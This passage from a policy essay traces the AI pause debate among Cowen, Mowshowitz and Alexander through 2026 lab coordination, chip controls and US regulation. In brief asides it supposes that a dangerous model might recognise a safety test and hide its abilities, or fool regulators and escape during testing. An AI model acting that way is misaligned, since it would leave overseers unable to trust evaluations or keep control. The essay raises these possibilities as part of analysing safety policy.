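Mowshowitz seems to have meant this. He says that if a single dial controlled progress in every field, including AI, he would turn it nearly all the way up, because a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions about AI. But nobody could enforce such a bargain on either camp, and he could promise only his own behaviour. The third trade would also give up the slowdown, which he had defended in March as practice for a time when the labs might badly need to slow down.

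### Coordination in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Such commitments require a company to pause even if its rivals don't, and Cowen's view of competition implies that these commitments won't last.

Cowen returned to the subject on 15 March in a Free Press column, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race". According to its subtitle, the government may be tempted to put the brakes on AI but "our enemies won't". According to a summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argues that America would lose its lead if it either slowed down or nationalised AI development. But in the closing passage, which he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful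 AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and he gives the Vietnam War as a reason to worry about America. He wants faster technology and some of the old anti-war left's suspicion of Washington. In 2023 he had called extending American dominance critically important. If that dominance is a danger, winning the race is worth less than he had suggested, though he clearly still prefers it to losing.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts that it matters who wins the race, but says the effect of safety work on it is "too small to matter" and may not even be negative. This answers people who oppose every safety measure for fear of losing to China. It works much less well against objections to a long pause, because a pause could use up America's lead.

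In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies raised the problem Cowen had described, that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but didn't say when anyone should use them.

Their bosses went further on 12 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed its direction (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In 2023 Mowshowitz had said that at most four labs needed to agree, and now the heads of the four biggest did, at least in principle. This is the best evidence so far for his view that coordination between labs was worth attempting.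 But they had not agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to begin without waiting for the government. Huamani and Chan (2026) listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Amodei's essay also shows where Cowen and Mowshowitz were each right. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because if they slowed further, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He accepts Cowen's premise about China but not his conclusion. A country with a lead can use some of it for safety without losing first place, and an attempt to slow down by that much would do less harm if it failed, as in the lower rows of the table. How much less depends on the consequences of being overtaken. An essay in Lawfare objects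 that talk of a race assumes a finish line. If there isn't one, a country may be able to recover from falling behind for a few months.

Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry angrily rejected the essay, which had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. One statement doesn't show that Beijing would refuse every deal, particularly since this proposal came with an attempt to hold China back. But neither government has offered anything better. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI. In September, AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argued that a country considering a slowdown must make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

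By December Amodei was saying much the same. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that he would back a pause only if it were global and verifiable and included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted such an agreement could last and preferred a mix of measures to slow AI development worldwide.

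Britain hopes to begin with something easier. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. China is in the G20, so the talks could give both governments some of the practice that Mowshowitz wanted for the labs. But none of those four subjects is a limit on training, so China could sign up to all of them without slowing down.

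## Did they have policies that could work?

In his Marginal Revolution post "The permanent pause?", Cowen calls the pause letter "striking for its absence of concrete, practicable recommendations". He also complains that the signers seem unaware of public choice.

The letter did include a list of recommendations beyond the pause. It asked for new regulators, tracking of powerful AI systems and large computing clusters, watermarks, audits, liability rules and public money for safety research. Cowen grants that few people oppose most of these, but he doubts that the American government could deliver them. Does regulation ever work so well, he asks, even in simpler areas? How long would it take? He wonders whether the result would be an institution "as good as the CDC". (In early 2020 the Centers for Disease Control sent out faulty coronavirus tests, while federal rules kept other laboratories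 from using their own.)

Cowen's charge conflates whether a policy is concrete enough for someone to start work on it with whether a real government would adopt it in a useful form. Whether the policy would lower the risk of extinction is a third question, since a policy can meet both of those conditions without lowering the risk.

### Is "stop" a policy?

Mowshowitz answered in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that the letter made a concrete recommendation, which was not to do the thing that most makes matters worse. He thought it silly to expect a two-page letter to analyse political economy, or to settle every later step before asking for the first. He compared this to refusing to call for a ceasefire until everyone agrees on the postwar trade deal. He added that if good rules take years to write, that is a reason to start early.

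He is right that stopping a training run is concrete. The ceasefire comparison is weaker, because a ceasefire saves lives from the first day even if the talks fail, while Mowshowitz expected almost no direct benefit from the pause. Most of the pause's value depended on what followed it, so Cowen had good reason to ask about that.

Mowshowitz also conceded that regulation usually misfires, and that a government could enforce a pause only through "extreme dystopian nightmares" that would also lock in the leading companies. He said he had no idea how to avoid this, but argued that a voluntary six-month pause wouldn't need enforcement. A few weeks later he wrote that people should expect many of the worst possible rules for AI, which would ruin useful products and do little about the long-term danger. He still wanted rules because he thought everyone would die by default.

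### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He was speaking for himself, and neither Alexander nor Mowshowitz contributed to the list. It is still the best test of Cowen's charge, because Cowen and Mowshowitz both responded to it. Like Mowshowitz, Muehlhauser thinks that America generally regulates too much but that AI is an exception.

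| Muehlhauser's idea | Cowen's response |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Control exports of frontier models, and restrict some access to them over the internet | Probably against the access limits; asks whether this means banning open source |
| 2. Require security features on cutting-edge chips | Against |
| 3. Track those chips, and license large clusters of them | Depends on how strict it is and who decides |
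| 4. License the development of frontier models | Same |
| 5. Require strong protection against theft of models | Same |
| 6. Require safety tests, some by an independent auditor | Same |
| 7. Fund specific kinds of safety research | No specific comment |
| 8. Fund research on defending computer systems | No specific comment |
| 9. Let labs cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law | No specific comment |
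| 10. Require reports of some AI incidents | No specific comment |
| 11. Clarify developers' liability for concrete harms | Against making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable |
| 12. Create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly | No specific comment |

Several of these ideas depend on one another. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips working together, so a government that tracks the chips and licenses large clusters knows which companies can train one. It can then require those companies to get a licence for the model itself, on condition that they test it and protect it against theft. Without the tracking, a company could avoid these requirements by training on undeclared chips.

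The chip features would help with enforcement. They could confirm that a chip was where its owner said it was, or limit how fast it exchanged data with other chips, which would make it hard to combine thousands of chips for one training run. They might also allow a remote shutdown in an emergency. Muehlhauser says manufacturers could add these features to existing chips with software updates, though features built into the silicon would be harder to tamper with.

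Safety testing is perhaps the hardest of these measures to do well. Before GPT-4 came out, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether the model could act dangerously on its own. Mowshowitz was glad of the precedent but thought the test nearly useless. ARC had examined a weaker version than the one OpenAI released, and less than two weeks after the release OpenAI connected the model to outside tools. He also pointed out that if a model were dangerous enough for such a test to catch, training it would already have been unsafe, and it might recognise the test and hide what it could do. A better test would still cost only a tiny fraction of what training does.

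Mowshowitz emphasised number 9, the antitrust exemption. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and people often claimed that it would forbid labs to slow down together. He thought the legal danger was overblown but the fear of it was a real obstacle, and he wanted similar protection from shareholder lawsuits. He called this the best kind of regulation because it removes a barrier to good behaviour. It is odd that Cowen passed over it, since a public choice economist has obvious reason to be suspicious when an industry's biggest companies are allowed to make agreements. Muehlhauser did say the exemption would need careful limits.

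Muehlhauser's list was much more concrete than the pause letter, but he said that none of the ideas was ready for immediate use and that any of them could turn out to be harmful.

### Cowen's objections and Mowshowitz's reply

Cowen could accept some of the ideas if regulators applied them liberally. He noted that new iPhones also need regulatory approval, and that this hasn't slowed progress much. But regulators can check a phone's radio signals against a fixed limit, and nobody in 2023 had a comparable limit for how dangerous an AI model may be. So Cowen was right to ask how strict the standard would be and who would decide, and the list contained no answer to either question.

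Cowen was harshest about Muehlhauser's proposed chip features, which he called a proposal for "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers. He predicted that they would drive activity underground and damage the reputation of effective altruism, the charitable movement to which many people worried about AI belong. He also asked whether he could still bring in a computer from Mexico, and Mowshowitz replied that of course he could. Muehlhauser had written only about cutting-edge chips, so Cowen's description was unfair to the proposal as written.

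His worry becomes more justified with time, though. Chips improve and training methods get more efficient, so the machines that can train a given model become cheaper and more common every year. Regulators who want to keep control of that model have to watch more and more computers, not just the newest chips. Mowshowitz also underrated Cowen's question about open source. Anyone who posts a model on the internet exports it to the whole world, so controlling exports "to anyone" would ban open release above the threshold.

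Cowen also complained that Muehlhauser proposed all these rules but left government subsidies for AI alone. He sarcastically suggested that people worried about AI might as well keep out Canadians, who are known for their work on it, or end high-skilled immigration altogether. Mowshowitz found this exasperating and thought critics should answer an early proposal with a real objection or a better idea. But he agreed with Cowen about the subsidies and wanted the government to stop encouraging the training of larger models. He considered all twelve of Muehlhauser's ideas net positive and a good set of first steps.

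He also allowed that Cowen could be right about liability. When the writer Jason Crawford suggested clear liability rules for AI, Mowshowitz said they made sense for ordinary accidents but would do "absolutely zero good" against extinction. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed everyone, and nobody would be left to sue. He feared that such rules might even make things worse by giving companies a financial reason to prevent small harms but not the largest one. That seems too pessimistic, since a lab that guards its models against theft to avoid lawsuits also makes some worse outcomes less likely. But liability can't make a company pay for the full risk it creates, which is why Muehlhauser's list also includes licences and tests.

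### Alexander on regulators and pauses

Alexander's March reply to Cowen contained no policy beyond its closing joke about obstructive regulators. In October 2023 he turned the joke into an argument. Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) reviews a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous and still couldn't agree about pausing it. He sorts their positions into five kinds:

- **Simple pause:** Labs stop for six months, as the pause letter asked. The organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for this.
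- **Surgical pause:** The leading labs stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for slightly less time than their lead over China. Nobody may know when that moment has come, or how long the lead is.
- **Regulatory pause:** Labs stop until an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exists to examine frontier models, for instance by asking them to hack computers or copy themselves.
- **Total stop:** Governments ban further progress, because a sufficiently capable AI could fool the regulators or escape during the tests.
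- **No pause:** Work continues at its current pace, because safety research is going well or a pause would backfire.

In "The permanent pause?", Cowen asked whether anyone can stop progress in AI without also stopping progress in safety testing. The surgical pause is a partial answer. Alexander agrees that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on, which is one reason to pause late.

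Alexander argues that regulatory agencies fail in a predictable way, usually preventing the harm they target but also blocking many good things. The FDA keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but people die waiting for good ones. San Francisco has few bad new houses because it approves hardly any new houses. If AI regulators behaved the same way, AI would be safe but progress would slow enormously. Alexander finds this depressing if the danger is more spam, but perhaps acceptable if it is the end of the world.

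One of his examples is wrong. He says America has had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, but a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The argument also works only when the danger comes from what the regulator obstructs. In 2020 the danger came from a virus, and obstructive testing rules helped it spread. An obstructive AI regulator might likewise stop American labs and do nothing about a Chinese one.

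Alexander's position was closer to Cowen's than their argument in March suggests. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but he thought that without AI people had a greater than 50 percent chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century. He therefore opposed a permanent ban, but thought that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot. He was also less sure than others that a long pause would require a police state, since California has more or less banned building houses without becoming one.

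### From SB 1047 to Washington

In 2024 Alexander and Mowshowitz both backed California's SB 1047, which would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

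A year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, under which the largest developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, supports SB 53, according to a summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin. Ball argues that early rules are hard to undo and can cause the outcomes they are meant to prevent, so governments should wait until a problem becomes clear. SB 53 fits that approach because incident reports help people see what the problem is, though they don't stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

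The federal government has since gone further than California, without a new law. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI limited the release of a model at the government's request.

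An American government has now used a version of Muehlhauser's first idea, though hardly as he intended. In *AI #173* (2026), written on the seventh day of the withdrawal, Mowshowitz gave slightly less than even odds that it would end by 1 July. It ended on 1 July. He argued that nobody can separate offensive from defensive hacking as finely as the dispute required. In his view, the only ways to keep people from getting around the filters on Fable, one of the two models, were to stop blocking similar requests or to remove much of its ability to write code.

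Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call this way of governing regulatory debt. The government avoids passing a law suited to the technology and relies on laws written for other purposes, and the problems build up. Cowen's distrust of Washington looks justified here. In early November, the public still couldn't see how the tests worked, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). But the episode also counts against the view that the government would never hold back a leading company's product. It probably didn't reduce the risk of extinction, because the models already existed inside Anthropic, whereas Muehlhauser's licence would have applied before anyone trained them.

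The government has also regulated chips, mostly with China in mind. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It closes a gap that had let Chinese labs use American chips without importing them. The rule does not create the register of large domestic clusters that Muehlhauser wanted.

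Congress hasn't passed any of its three main AI proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The power to limit capability growth comes closest to what the pause letter's signers wanted.

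None of the three would override stronger state laws. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), Patrick McLaughlin worries about a "50-state tollbooth problem", like the tolls that slowed shipping on the medieval Rhine.

Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Amodei has offered them another idea, a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Parekh (2026) describes the proposal in *AI: Pacing 2.0* and says a 14-day version already operates inside Anthropic. But any bill also has to get past a president who favours light regulation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a chance for a modest law that addresses core concerns without interfering with innovation. Such a law is the most likely to pass, though it may well do the least to reduce the risk of extinction.

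### Cowen's position in 2026

In July 2026 Cowen himself signed an open letter. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the letter with more than 200 signers, all economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number of signers at nearly 2,000. The letter says AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed" to steer AI so that it benefits society.

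The "We Must Act Now" statement doesn't name any guardrails. The blogger Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, wanted to know exactly what the actions were. Cowen had asked almost the same question about the pause letter. Karpf, in *on the strategic function of anodyne statements*, calls the statement about the most anodyne document imaginable. The economist Arnold Kling (2026), in *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, was surprised that Cowen would sign something any libertarian could see would end badly. He attributed Cowen's decision to "mood affiliation", Cowen's own term for choosing opinions because they suit one's mood.

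Signing the statement doesn't contradict what Cowen said about extinction, because the statement never mentions extinction. Nor does it call for anyone to stop building anything. But signing it does weaken his 2023 complaint, because if a short statement can usefully call for institutions without designing them, then so could the pause letter, as Mowshowitz had said. The one risk the statement names, large-scale job displacement, also fits poorly with Cowen's views. Fortune's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026) had reported in May that he didn't think mass unemployment was the main problem.

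John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, made the public choice case against the statement on a Cato Institute podcast. He said that before regulating, economists should identify a market failure, show that a rule could fix it and consider how the regulator might fail. He expects a regulator who approves models before release to begin by asking them who won the 2020 election. That is a fair warning about censorship, but the market failure behind extinction risk isn't hard to find. A company that builds a dangerous system keeps the profits while putting everyone else's lives at risk, and Mowshowitz had defended safety rules on this basis in 2023. Showing that a particular rule would help is the harder part of Cochrane's test.

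Cowen still wants light regulation. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) describes a 22 October post in which he argued that much of the American economy becomes overregulated once rules arrive, so AI can do without many for now. He wrote that overregulation "will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". He offered no data, but it is plausible that governments add rules more readily than they remove them.

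Cowen also has a fiscal reason for not wanting to slow AI down. In the keynote summarised in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits*, he calls AI America's "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. But he forecasts that AI will add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, so a one-year delay would leave the economy roughly half a percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. That is a lot of money, but it would be worth losing if the delay really did reduce the chance that everyone dies, even slightly.

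Cowen doubts that it would. His argument for waiting also assumes that people will still be around to correct the mistake if the rules come too late. That assumption is reasonable for nearly every other industry, but it is disputed for AI.
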